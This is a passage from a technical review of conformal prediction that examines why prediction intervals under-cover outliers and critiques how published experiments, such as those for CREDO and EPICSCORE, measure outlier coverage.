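Outliers need a margin of 4.93. When σ is 1.5 times as large on outliers, their intervals are visibly wider than the rest, but the margin is still only about half of what is needed, so the intervals miss 39% of responses.

Calibration can't raise the threshold enough to make up the difference, because only one calibration score in twenty comes from an outlier. The threshold would be 1.94 if the intervals missed every outlier and 1.62 if they covered every outlier. The 1.5 row would need a threshold of 3.29 to reach 90% coverage on outliers.

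The threshold falls as coverage of outliers improves, which also affects typical points. Going from constant width to the correct σ makes the intervals for typical points about 7% shorter and lowers their coverage from 92.4% to the 90% target. If σ is too large on outliers, coverage of typical points falls slightly below the target.

Comparing methods by average interval length, shown in the last column, can hide poor coverage on outliers. The first three rows have almost identical averages, and the row with correct coverage on outliers is about 2% longer. Someone who picked the shortest average would choose σ = 1.5 by a small margin.

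### When a single threshold suits every input

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, give conditions under which the normalised score has the right coverage for any grouping of the inputs by their features. The distribution of the score must not depend on x, a property that statisticians call pivotal. The calibration data must also be independent of the group that the test point belongs to, which independent draws ensure automatically. They prove that the score is pivotal if the responses follow

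y = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε,

where ε comes from one fixed distribution of any shape, and the model knows μ and σ. The input can shift and stretch the distribution of prices but cannot change its shape.

How much the shape of the error distribution matters depends on the target coverage. For 90% coverage, the bell curve, the uniform distribution and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, need margins of 1.64, 1.56 and 1.63 standard deviations. For 99% coverage, they need 2.58, 1.71 and 3.26. So if mansions have heavier-tailed errors than ordinary houses, then even with a perfect estimate of the standard deviation, a 90% interval may be wide enough while a 99% interval is much too narrow.

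The estimates need not be exact. Dewolf and colleagues show that two kinds of error do no harm:

- σ̂ = λσ, meaning that the estimate is wrong by the same factor everywhere;
- μ̂ − μ = λ′σ̂, meaning that the prediction is off by the same multiple of the uncertainty everywhere.

This was tested on simulated data where the noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, with the points sorted into three equal groups by variance. At a 90% target, the constant-width score covers 95.1% of the low-variance group, 90.4% of the middle group and 85.6% of the high-variance group. Dividing the score by the true σ changes these to 90.5%, 90.2% and 89.8%. Multiplying σ by five doesn't change the normalised score's coverage, but it disrupts the CQR-type score's coverage because that score's correction is additive. Adding enough random noise to σ disrupts the normalised score's coverage too.

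In another simulation, the responses lie one unit below μ(x) for some inputs and one unit above it for others, while the noise grows with μ(x). None of the scores with a single threshold is conditionally valid, even with the true μ(x) and σ(x). Dividing by σ(x) does not cancel the one-unit offset, because the offset is more standard deviations where the noise is smaller.

Dewolf and colleagues tested a deliberately wrong σ that is far too large where the noise is low, based on a pattern they had seen in fitted models. When points are grouped by this estimated variance, the normalised score covers 88.6%, 89.7% and 93.1% of them, while the constant-width score covers 90.5% in all three groups. The constant-width score's coverage looks even only because the wrong estimate puts low-noise and high-noise points in the same groups.

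These conditions are sufficient but stronger than necessary, because for one target rate only the quantile Q(x) has to match, not the whole distribution. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the same point about its own condition for predicting several responses at once.

### Extrapolation

σ(x) is hardest to get right where the model has seen little data. A neural network built from ReLU units, a very common design, computes a function made of straight pieces, and the training data determine where the pieces join. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that no data exist beyond the training range to create further joins, so the outermost piece continues indefinitely. The network does the same arithmetic there as on familiar inputs, and nothing in its output signals trouble.

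The paper uses the function x² on the range from −3 to 3 to illustrate how such networks fit data. The tangent to this curve at x = 3 has slope 6 and reaches 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. Suppose the members of an ensemble all continue in straight lines from that point, with slopes that vary around 6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their predictions at x > 3 then have a standard deviation of 0.2·(x − 3), while the error of their average is (x − 3)².

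| x | Ensemble disagreement | Error | Error ÷ disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 9 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 49 | 35 |

The ensemble becomes less certain further out, as it should. But its uncertainty grows sevenfold between x = 4 and x = 10 while its error grows 49-fold, so no single threshold fits both points.

Real ensembles can do worse than this. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, trained networks to predict the energy of arrangements of carbon atoms. They built ensembles of 100 models by resampling the data, using dropout, varying the random starts, or taking snapshots from a single training run. Then they stretched and compressed diamond, graphene and graphite by 10% or 20%, which took the networks outside their training data. For all four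 kinds of ensemble and all three crystals, the disagreement among the models rose more slowly than the error at first, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing.

The cause is unclear. Kurniawan and colleagues suspected their tanh units, whose output saturates, or levels off, for large inputs. But those units were also saturated near the crystal's normal spacing, well inside the training range. Raising the dropout rate widened the uncertainty for stretched diamond but barely changed it for compressed diamond.

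*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) compares ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs on which single networks are about equally uncertain. Networks disagree no more on the out-of-distribution inputs, whereas exact Bayesian inference gives a higher variance there.

Cabezas and colleagues point out that tree-based predictions can become constant outside the training range. A forest trained only on houses of up to 500 square metres predicts the same price for a house of 600 square metres and one of 2,000. Its trees also disagree by the same amount about both, so σ is identical. If prices rise by 3 thousand dollars per square metre, the forest underestimates the price of the larger house by 4.2 million dollars more than that of the smaller one.

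### Residual models

A residual model has no data to learn from in a region without training points. Where there are only a few points, it tends to underestimate errors, because the training residuals it learns from are often biased downwards, as Lei and colleagues note.

Training residuals underestimate the errors on new houses most where data are few, so a single threshold cannot correct the bias everywhere. Suppose the model predicts the average price of the m most similar training houses, counting the house itself if it is in the training set, and all m have the same true average price and the same noise. The training residuals then have a variance of (1 − 1/m) times the noise variance, and the errors on new houses have a variance of (1 + 1/m) times the noise variance. The typical training residual is therefore 99% of the typical new error with 100 similar houses, 71% with three mansions,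 and zero with one.

If the threshold suits ordinary houses, estimating the typical error on a new mansion at 71% of its actual size gives mansions about 76% coverage instead of 90%. Even this figure assumes that the residual model perfectly learns the average size of the residuals from three mansion sales.

Interval widths are often estimated from training residuals, which tend to be smaller than the errors on new data. Kato, Tax and Loog (2024), in *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity*, fit a model, then train a second model of the same kind to predict the logarithms of its absolute training residuals. With 100 to 1,000 data points, average coverage stayed at or near the target for every score they tried, but the normalised intervals from a neural network sometimes became abruptly less efficient at the smaller sizes. Plassier and colleagues use held-out residuals, which would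 remove the downward bias, but the held-out set may contain no outliers.

### Predictions centred in the wrong place

An interval also needs extra width when its centre is wrong. Suppose the noise at an outlier is normal with standard deviation 1 and the prediction is too low by 3. A margin of 1.64 on each side would cover 90% of responses if the prediction were well centred, but here it covers about 9%. Reaching 90% takes a margin of about 4.28.

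Calibration maintains coverage when the bias is the same for every point, because the calibration errors include it. *Bias-Aware Conformal Prediction for Metric-Based Imaging Pipelines* (2024) proves that a constant bias of b lengthens a symmetric interval by at most 2|b|. When the bias affects only the 5% of points that are outliers, the calibration threshold barely moves, so the intervals can still miss those points.

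That leaves σ(x) to account for the bias, and the usual epistemic estimates don't. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three terms:

noise variance + bias² + variance of the model's prediction.

Disagreement within an ensemble estimates the last term, or part of it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that epistemic uncertainty methods are therefore incomplete by construction. They trained ten networks on a simulated curve that wiggles rapidly where the noise is low and is smooth where the noise is high. In the wiggly part, the networks were systematically wrong but agreed with one another, so the epistemic estimate stayed low.

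The ensemble's disagreement was also too small as an estimate of variance alone. Jiménez and colleagues trained 200 models, ten on each of 20 fresh datasets, to measure how much predictions actually vary. The ensemble had captured the variation from random starts but not from the data. The other methods they tested also underestimated the variance. They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. This is sensible when interpreting a single estimate but hard to apply in a conformal score, because a bound that is tight for ordinary houses and loose for mansions is not proportional to the true uncertainty.

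The networks also estimated the noise, but their estimate was too large in the wiggly part because it included some of the networks' bias. A σ(x) that adds both kinds of uncertainty would therefore recover some of the missing width. This works only where the training data include points on which the model is visibly wrong, so it should help least with the most isolated outliers.

### Why the asymptotic theorems offer little help

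The theorems in the previous section promise correct coverage at nearly every input as the data grow, provided that the estimates converge to the truth. If they converge to something else, more data do not repair the outliers. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) works this out for the constant-width score. If the fitted function approaches some μ̃ instead of the true μ, coverage at x approaches

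η(x) = P(|μ(x) + ε − μ̃(x)| ≤ q | X = x),

where ε is the noise and q is the limiting threshold. In the example above, with a bias of 3 and a threshold of 1.64, η(x) is about 9%. A straight-line model of price against floor area could have such a limit if large houses cost more per square metre, because ordinary sales would determine most of the line. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) has a matching result for CQR-type intervals: if the estimated ends converge to the wrong limits, the final interval converges to the wrong interval plus a constant that restores the average.

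Even when the estimates do converge, the rate depends on how much data lies nearby. Conrad, Isaev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Validity*, give a bound for finite samples. It applies to a conformal method that gives weight only to calibration points near a randomly chosen centre close to the test point. Up to a constant factor, the coverage error is at most

h^β + √(L / (n·p_min·h^d)) + L / (n·p_min·h^d), with L = log(4/δ).

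Here n is the number of calibration points, d the number of features, h the radius of the neighbourhood, and δ the probability that the bound fails. The exponent β describes how smoothly the score distribution changes with x, and p_min is the lowest input density. The product n·p_min·h^d is roughly the number of calibration points in the emptiest neighbourhood.

This example uses 10,000 calibration points, h = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and sets the unknown constant to 1. With one feature and a density of 1, about 1,000 points are nearby and the middle term is 0.07. At a density of 0.05, about 50 points are nearby and the term is 0.30, so the bound would allow 60% coverage. With three features at that density, the expected number of nearby points is 0.5 and the term is about 3, which is uninformative because a coverage error cannot exceed 1. The theorem also requires p_min to be above zero, which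 rules out normally distributed inputs because their density falls towards zero in the tails.

For scores such as CQR's, Conrad and colleagues can replace the h^β term with an error term for the learned score. That error term is small only if the quantile estimates are accurate throughout the neighbourhood, and they may not be for an outlier such as a mansion.

Limits are also hard to apply to outliers. The theorems fix an input and let the sample grow, so every mansion eventually gets neighbours. But a point is an outlier because it has few neighbours at the current sample size. If a city has 3 mansions in 1,000 sales, it will have about 300 in 100,000. Mansions are then well covered by data, and the outlier is something rarer, such as a castle.

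## How is coverage on outliers measured?

No theorem gives the rate at which intervals cover the outliers in a data set of a given size, so researchers estimate it by experiment. The usual experiment has four steps.

1. Split the data at random into training, calibration and test parts, fit the model and set the threshold.
2. Apply a rule that labels some of the test points as outliers, using only their features.
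3. Compute outlier coverage, the share of the labelled points whose intervals contain the true response.
4. Repeat with new random splits and average the results.

If I_out is the set of labelled points, step 3 computes

outlier coverage = (1/|I_out|) · Σ 1{Y_i ∈ C(X_i)}, summed over the points i in I_out,

where 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false.

The rule in step 2 must not use the responses. A rule that used prices would pick out the house sold cheaply to the owner's nephew, which a good interval should miss. Intervals with conditional coverage would cover 90% of any group chosen by features alone, apart from chance variation. Low coverage on such a group is therefore evidence against conditional coverage, even if the rule is a poor detector of outliers. Coverage near 90% is weaker evidence, because the rule may have failed to pick out the outliers.

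### CREDO's protocol

In the CREDO experiments, Cabezas and colleagues use twelve regression data sets with between 1,030 and 54,000 rows. Each of 30 random splits puts 56% of the rows in the training set, 24% in the calibration set and 20% in the test set, and the target coverage is 90%. To label outliers, they reduce the features of the test points to two dimensions with t-SNE and run the Local Outlier Factor detector on the result, with 15 neighbours. They label the 5% of points with the highest scores as outliers.

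They also report a length ratio, the mean interval length on the labelled outliers divided by the mean length on the 20% of test points with the lowest scores, which are the most central. The ratio excludes the middle 75% of the test set.

#### t-SNE

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) draws a map of data that have many features, usually for a plot. For each point i, it converts the distances to all other points into affinities that add up to 1:

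P(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²).

The algorithm sets the scale σ_i for each point so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. A house in a dense part of the data gets a small σ_i and an isolated mansion gets a large one.

The affinity of a pair of points is P_ij = (P(j|i) + P(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points. On the map, a pair's affinity is proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance between the two points. The algorithm moves the points on the map until the two sets of affinities match as closely as it can make them. It usually stops at a local optimum, so a different starting position can produce a different map.

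#### Local Outlier Factor

Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It estimates each density from the distances to the k nearest neighbours. The score is the average density of the point's neighbours divided by the point's own density. If a house is typically 4 units from its 15 nearest neighbours, and they are typically 1 unit from theirs, its score is about 4. A score near 1 means that the point's density is about the same as its neighbours'.

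The detector needs a cut-off to turn scores into labels. In the Python library scikit-learn, the user sets this cut-off by choosing the "contamination", which is the share of points to label as outliers (*Novelty and Outlier Detection*, scikit-learn guide).

LOF measures how isolated a point is relative to its nearest neighbours. Suppose 30 mansions in the test set are spread out evenly, far from each other and farther from everything else. The 15 nearest neighbours of each mansion are all mansions, so every mansion scores about 1 and none is labelled an outlier. If there were only five mansions, most of the 15 neighbours of each would be ordinary houses in much denser surroundings, and all five mansions would score high.

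CREDO's protocol uses 15 neighbours to label outliers in every data set, so the labels' meaning varies between them. Fifteen neighbours are 7% of the test set in the smallest data set and 0.14% in the largest. In the largest, a group of 30 similar points would be under 0.3% of the test set but might not be labelled outliers. This is partly reasonable, since the training set would contain about 84 similar points.

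### EPICSCORE's image protocol

The EPICSCORE paper includes a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. Cabezas and colleagues put 10% of the photographs in the test set. A neural network converts each photograph into 512 numbers, and a random forest predicts the class from them. A conformal method then returns a set of possible classes instead of an interval, with a target coverage of 80%.

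The labelling again applies LOF to a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the test points, this time with a contamination of 10%, which would label 600 images as outliers. But the comparison uses only the 150 images with the highest LOF scores and the 150 most typical ones, so the outliers are 2.5% of the test set. The contamination setting doesn't affect which images are chosen, because it changes the cut-off and not the ranking.

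The paper compares the sizes of the prediction sets in the two groups. Larger sets for outliers show that the method responds to isolation, but not how often the sets contain the right class. For coverage, the paper uses a test that needs no outlier labels.

### What t-SNE does to outliers

The t-SNE step is the weakest part of both protocols because a point's affinities P(j|i) can stay the same when it moves far from its neighbours. Suppose a mansion has σ = 1 and three neighbours at squared distances of 1, 2 and 5. Its affinities to them are 57%, 35% and 8%. If the mansion moves so that the squared distances are 100, 101 and 104, its nearest neighbour is 10 units away instead of 1, but the affinities are still 57%, 35% and 8%. Adding 99 to each squared distance multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the affinities are normalised.

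The affinities from the three houses to the mansion do fall, because the mansion is no longer a plausible neighbour for any of them. But P_ij averages the two directions, so the total affinity of any point is at least 1/(2n), half the average total of 1/n, however far away the point is. The map has to put the mansion near something to match that total.

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this floor to prove a limit on how isolated a point can look. They measure the gap between one point and the others as a multiple of the others' diameter. For large data sets, no finished t-SNE map can show a gap of more than about 3.3 diameters, even if the true gap is a thousand diameters.

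That limit alone would not affect LOF much, since a point separated by a tenth of a diameter would already stand out. But Bergam and colleagues find that in practice the maps seldom show gaps above 0.2 diameters and sometimes place an outlier among the other points. In one test on 5,050 financial transactions, the 50 fraudulent ones were outliers in the original 30 features, but t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary ones. Principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most, kept most of the frauds apart. They conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for detecting outliers.

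Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agree that t-SNE does not preserve distances in the original data, but they show that maps of single-cell data can still carry useful information about neighbourhoods and classes. This is only a partial defence of using the maps to label outliers, because LOF depends on the distances between points, which a map can get wrong even when it gets the neighbours right. *Quantifying Cell-State Densities in Single-Cell Phenotypic Landscapes using Mellon* warns that density estimates made on maps from similar tools are unstable when the map is unstable.

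Even so, the labels in CREDO's protocol do pick out points that are hard to cover, though probably not the most isolated ones. On the star data set, one method covers 74% of the labelled points and 90% of all test points, whereas random labels would give about 90% for both.

### Test neighbours and training neighbours

CREDO's protocol runs the detector on the test points alone, so it finds points that are isolated from other test points but not necessarily from the training data. The scikit-learn guide distinguishes outlier detection, which looks for unusual points within one sample, from novelty detection, which compares new points with a training set.

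A point can be an outlier relative to the test set but not the training set. In CREDO's protocol, the training set is 2.8 times as large as the test set. Suppose the area around a test mansion contains, on average, 0.5 other test points and therefore 1.4 training points. If points fall independently, the mansion has no test neighbours there 61% of the time and at least one training neighbour 75% of the time. Both happen about 46% of the time, and the detector then labels the mansion an outlier even though the model had relevant training data.

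If the test and training points come from the same distribution, this matters less with more data, because both sets are dense in the same places. It matters a lot when the distributions differ. If the test set contains 30 similar foreign farmhouses, they form a cluster and get ordinary outlier scores, even though the model has never seen anything like them. The scikit-learn guide notes that novelties may form a dense cluster, whereas its outlier detectors assume that outliers do not.

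Cabezas and colleagues keep the labels separate from the training data because CREDO widens intervals according to the distance to training points. Labelling outliers by the same distance would select the points where CREDO is built to widen intervals, which would make the comparison with other methods unfair. An independent detector avoids this, but its labels are less relevant.

### What wrong labels do to the result

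The 5% cut-off is a convention. The detector labels 5% of the points as outliers even if the data are spread evenly and contain none, and it labels only 5% even if 15% of the points are isolated.

If a share p of the labelled points are true outliers, measured coverage is approximately

p × (coverage on outliers) + (1 − p) × (coverage on typical points).

The previous section had an example in which outliers have errors three times as large as typical points, and constant-width intervals cover 45% of outliers and 92.4% of typical points. Outlier coverage in an experiment would then depend heavily on the labels:

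| Share of labelled points that are true outliers | Measured outlier coverage |
|---|---|
| 100% | 45% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% (random labels) | 90% |

If only a fifth of the points a detector flags are true outliers (p = 20%), a serious coverage failure on outliers would look mild. Differences between methods would shrink in the same proportion. If one method's coverage is 30 percentage points higher than another's on true outliers and equal on typical points, the measured gap would be only six points. Labeling typical points as outliers mostly hides failures, so measured outlier coverage tends to be too high.

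Measuring coverage on the most extreme 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of points would show whether it keeps falling as the points become more isolated, although the smallest groups contain very few points.

### What the length ratio leaves out

The length ratio shows whether a method widens its intervals on outliers, but not whether they are wide enough, because its formula doesn't use the responses. In the same example, intervals 1.5 times as long on outliers cover 61% of them, and 90% coverage requires a ratio of 3. If outliers were no harder to predict than typical points, the right ratio would be 1, and a higher ratio would make the intervals wider than necessary.

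The CREDO paper treats a higher length ratio as better. This is justified only if every method compared is still below the right ratio, and the right ratio is unknown for real data. On the wave-energy data set, for example, the adaptive version of CREDO ties for the highest length ratio (1.25), but its 84% outlier coverage is no better than that of methods with lower ratios.

A few very long intervals can also dominate the mean. For example, using the widths from the CREDO house example, suppose nine of ten outliers have intervals of 62 thousand dollars and the tenth has one of 522 thousand. If central points also have intervals of 62 thousand, the ratio of mean lengths is 1.74, even though nine of the ten outliers got no extra width. The median length is 62 thousand for both groups.

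The ratio still helps explain low coverage on outliers. A ratio close to 1 means the method barely widens its intervals for these points, while a ratio of 2 means it widens them, but not enough.

### Sampling error

Outlier groups are small. The concrete data set has 1,030 rows, so the test set has 206 and the 5% rule labels about ten of them. If true coverage is 90%, the standard error of the coverage measured on ten independent points is

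√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10) ≈ 0.095.

One split with ten outliers can only give coverage in multiples of 10%. Even if the intervals cover all ten, true coverage could plausibly be as low as 74%, since intervals with 74% coverage would still cover all ten about 5% of the time.

Averaging over 30 splits reduces this error by an amount that depends on how the splits overlap. The CREDO paper gives a figure in parentheses after each coverage value and describes it as twice the standard deviation. On the concrete dataset, these figures are between 0.03 and 0.05. Twice the standard deviation between single splits would be about 0.19, so the description can't be right. Twice the standard error of a 30-split average would be 2 × 0.095 / √30 ≈ 0.035, which fits. The EPICSCORE paper also mixes up the two terms in one of its tables, which has "twice the standard deviation" in the caption and "2 * SE" in the column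 heading.

The formula assumes that the 30 splits are independent, but they are not, because they all use the same 1,030 rows. Each row is in the test set about six times. If the detector picked the same isolated rows whenever they appeared, the 30 splits would contain about 310 outlier labels but only about 52 different rows. If each row's response were also always inside its interval or always outside, the experiment would contain only 52 independent observations, and twice the standard error would be 0.084.

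| Data set | Rows | Outliers per split | Standard error, one split | 2 × SE, 30 independent splits | Figure in the paper | 2 × SE, same rows recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1,030 | 10 | 0.095 | 0.035 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.084 |
| Star | 2,161 | 22 | 0.064 | 0.024 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.058 |
| Cycle | 9,568 | 96 | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.027 |
| Homes | 21,613 | 216 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
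| Wave energy | 54,000 | 540 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.012 |

The last column is a worst case because labels change from split to split, since each test set has a different map, and refitting the model moves the intervals. The real uncertainty is probably between the values in the fifth and last columns. Running 3,000 splits would make the published figure ten times smaller without adding any new houses or concrete blocks to the data.

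Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable than the individual figures. If all methods use the same splits and labels, they share the resulting errors, and the difference between two methods depends only on the points that one covers and the other misses. But on the concrete data, a difference of five percentage points amounts to half an outlier per split.

Distinguishing 85% from 90% coverage takes a standard error of about 0.025, or roughly 144 independent outliers. A single split with a 20% test set and a 5% cut-off would need 14,400 rows to provide them. A design that needs fewer rows is to label outliers once, on the whole data set, and rotate the test set so that each row is tested exactly once. This uses every outlier and makes the independent observations easy to count.

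### Distance to the training data

Instead of labelling a fixed share of the test points, an experiment can measure how far each one is from the training data and report coverage at different distances. Chen and Ferson (2026), in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*, define distance-stratified coverage this way. They sort points into bins by distance and compute, for each bin b,

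ξ_b = the share of points in bin b whose responses fall inside their prediction sets.

Measuring coverage in bins by distance can show whether it declines gradually or drops sharply beyond some point, which a single number for all outliers can't show. Each bin's estimate has sampling error, and the farthest bins usually contain the fewest points.

Which points count as outliers depends on the distance used. Chen and Ferson use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the mean of the training data, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the features. It works well if the data form one cloud, but poorly in the EPICSCORE simulation, where 85% of the data lie in two dense bands. The mean is about 4.9, between the bands, and the nearly empty stretch from 7 to 8 is closer to it than either band is. The Mahalanobis distance would therefore make that stretch look more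 typical than the bands.

The distance to the k-th nearest training point, which CREDO uses internally, handles gaps correctly. But it has the circularity problem described above and treats all features alike. For example, if house prices don't depend on the colour of the front door, a house with an unusually coloured door is far from the training data, but its price is easy to predict.

### Rolling windows over an extrapolation score

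Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, propose a score that takes the response into account. They assume that the function being estimated, such as the average price, changes no faster outside the observed range than somewhere inside it. This assumption gives upper and lower bounds on the function at any new point. Their extrapolation score is the gap between the two bounds divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

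Suppose the training houses go up to 500 square metres, and within that range the price rises by 2 to 4 thousand dollars per square metre. The average price of a 600-square-metre house must then be 200 to 400 thousand dollars above the average at 500. This range is 200 thousand dollars wide, so if the noise has a standard deviation of 50 thousand, the score is 200/50 = 4. A score of 0 means that the data determine the average price, and a score above 1 means that the uncertainty from extrapolation is larger than the noise.

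An unusual door doesn't raise the score if the price doesn't vary with doors. In simulations, Pfister and Bühlmann compare the score with the distance to the nearest training point. They rank points from least to most extreme by each measure, and errors rise sharply after half of the points for the distance and after about three quarters for the score. The simulations have two or eight features, but the simulated function depends on only one, which favours the score.

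To measure coverage, they sort the points by score and compute coverage within a window that slides along the sorted list. The windows hold 100 points for a data set on trees and 400 for one on abalone shells. With a target of 80%, the standard errors of coverage within a window are 0.04 and 0.02. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their points, so the curve looks smooth even when it is wrong, and a dip about as long as one window may be due to chance.

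The score also depends on its assumption being true. If prices start to rise much faster above 500 square metres, the score understates how far the predictions could be off, and we can't tell from the data in advance whether this will happen. Pfister and Bühlmann also build prediction intervals from the same bounds, and testing those intervals against this score is circular in the same way as testing CREDO against nearest-neighbour distance.

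### Holding out a range or a cluster

Researchers can also deliberately isolate test points from the training data. Pfister and Bühlmann sort the trees by crown area and the shells by length, cut each data set into eight blocks of about equal size, and predict each block from the other seven. For comparison, they do the same with eight random blocks. In the house example, isolating the test points would mean training a model on houses of up to 300 square metres and testing it on larger ones. Researchers can also hold out a cluster of similar points instead of a range.

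This design removes the doubt about labels, because every held-out point is isolated by construction. The test groups are also large. With 4,000 rows, each block has 500 points, so the standard error at 80% coverage is 0.018. However, the blocks differ in difficulty, because six of the eight have training data on both sides and only the two end blocks require predictions beyond the observed range. Chen and Ferson split benchmark data by quantiles of the Mahalanobis distance to compare the centre of the data with its outer shell.

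The held-out points are no longer exchangeable with the calibration points, so the experiment measures coverage on points like the foreign farmhouse and provides little evidence about coverage on points like the mansion.

A small change would turn it into a test of rare points. In a data set with 400 mansions, five would go into the training and calibration sets and the other 395 into the test set. Coverage on mansions depends on the data used to build the model and the threshold, not on how many mansions are in the test set. Coverage on the 395 test mansions would therefore estimate coverage in a city where mansions are that rare, with a standard error of about 0.015. The five mansions would need to vary between repetitions, because the result could depend on which ones are chosen.

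### Simulations with known coverage

In a simulation, the researcher knows the distribution of the response at every input and can calculate conditional coverage directly. If the response at x follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, an interval from l to u covers it with probability

Φ((u − m)/s) − Φ((l − m)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. With m = 1.9 and s = 1.5, an interval from 0.9 to 2.9 has 50% coverage. No test responses are needed, so the result has no sampling error of the kind in the table above, and no detector has to guess which points are outliers. Every repetition can also use a completely new data set, which makes the repetitions independent.

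The EPICSCORE simulation has a known distribution and a nearly empty region, so coverage there could be calculated. Cabezas and colleagues instead plot the intervals and compare their widths by eye.

In a simulation, the result depends on the function the researcher chooses. Chen and Ferson train on 40 points from the curve y = x³, with x between −4 and 4, and test between −8 and 8. The curve rises from 64 at x = 4 to 512 at x = 8, which is difficult for any method that extrapolates in a straight line. Pfister and Bühlmann choose functions whose slopes outside the training region are never more extreme than those inside it, so their own assumption always holds. These simulations can show how a method succeeds or fails under known conditions, but not how often real outliers resemble those conditions.

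## Which general tests of uneven coverage detect failure on outliers?

A measurement of outlier coverage is only as reliable as the rule that labels the outliers. Several other tests need no outlier labels and look for uneven coverage anywhere in the input space. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) review most of them in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* and compare them on simulated data. A clear failure means that coverage is uneven, but the low coverage may not be on the outliers. A pass may only mean that there were too few outliers to affect the result.

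The main example in this section has 5% outliers with 60% coverage and 95% typical points with 91.6% coverage. Overall coverage is 90%.

### Coverage within groups

The simplest tests divide the test points into G groups and compute the coverage C_g of each. The groups usually come from k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. The coverage gap is the average distance from the target:

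CovGap = (1/G) · Σ |C_g − (1 − α)|, summed over the groups g.

A weighted version replaces 1/G with each group's share of the test points. Feature-stratified coverage is the lowest coverage of any group, min C_g. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) uses the difference between the highest and lowest coverage across ten clusters, a measure that also penalises overcoverage.

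The results of these measures depend on which clusters the outliers join. If the outliers are all mansions and k-means gives them their own cluster, feature-stratified coverage is 60%. But outliers may have little in common, and a castle, a houseboat and a converted church would each join the nearest cluster of ordinary houses. If the outliers spread evenly over ten equal clusters, every cluster has 90% coverage and the tests detect no failure. If they all join one of the ten, that cluster is half outliers and has 76% coverage.

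More clusters would separate the outliers better but leave fewer points in each. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) recommends hundreds of points per group. With 300 per group, a test set of 1,500 points has five groups, each four times as large as the set of 75 outliers.

Chance also produces gaps. If every group has exactly 90% coverage and contains 250 points, the average measured gap is still about 0.015. The lowest of several noisy estimates is also biased downwards. Boruah (2026), in *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction*, corrects for this by subtracting the shortfall that chance alone would produce:

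null = L − E[min_b Binomial(n_b, L)/n_b],

where L is the method's overall coverage and n_b is the number of test points in group b. Boruah groups points into quartiles of the predicted value. The smallest data set has 437 rows and 88 test points, or about 22 per quartile, and there the expected shortfall is between 0.061 and 0.096, depending on the method. That is between a third and two thirds of the shortfalls observed. On the two largest data sets, with over 20,000 rows each, it is about 0.01. The correction overturned an earlier finding that CQR fails this test: it now failed on only one of five data sets.

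Outlier coverage doesn't have this downward bias, because the labelling rule picks the group before anyone looks at the responses.

Coverage can also be even across groups but uneven within them. Boruah tested a method that sets a separate threshold for each quartile. The differences in coverage between quartiles were close to what chance would produce, but when Boruah split each quartile in two, the worst group's coverage fell short by more than chance would explain on three of the five data sets.

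### Worst-slab coverage

Worst-slab coverage (WSC) searches for a badly covered group instead of fixing the groups in advance. A slab is the set of points between two parallel planes,

{x : a ≤ v·x ≤ b},

where v is a direction, such as a weighted sum of floor area and number of bedrooms. The search tries many random directions and reports the lowest coverage in any slab that holds at least a share δ of the points.

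The minimum share δ dilutes small groups. Even if all outliers in the main example lie at one end of some direction, which is the easiest case for the search, the slab must still include enough typical points to reach δ.

| Minimum share δ | Coverage in the slab |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 76% |
| 20% | 84% |

If half of the outliers are very large houses and half are very small ones, a 20% slab contains only one of these groups and has 88% coverage. Outliers scattered in the middle of the data, or unusual only in their combination of features, may not fall together in any one slab.

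*TABRELIBENCH* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the 20% minimum. The benchmark has 81 regression data sets and at most 5,000 test points per split. It searches half of the test points one feature at a time, cutting each numeric feature into five bins and merging any bin with less than a fifth of the points. It selects the bin with the lowest coverage and measures that bin's coverage on the other half, which removes the bias from the search. It accepts data sets with as few as 200 rows, where a bin could hold only ten points.

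Zhao and colleagues tried nine conformal methods, several of which adapt to the input, on top of existing models. None consistently brought worst-slab coverage closer to the target. This is evidence about large regions, and in the main example, raising outlier coverage from 60% to 75% would raise the coverage of a 20% slab by only about three percentage points.

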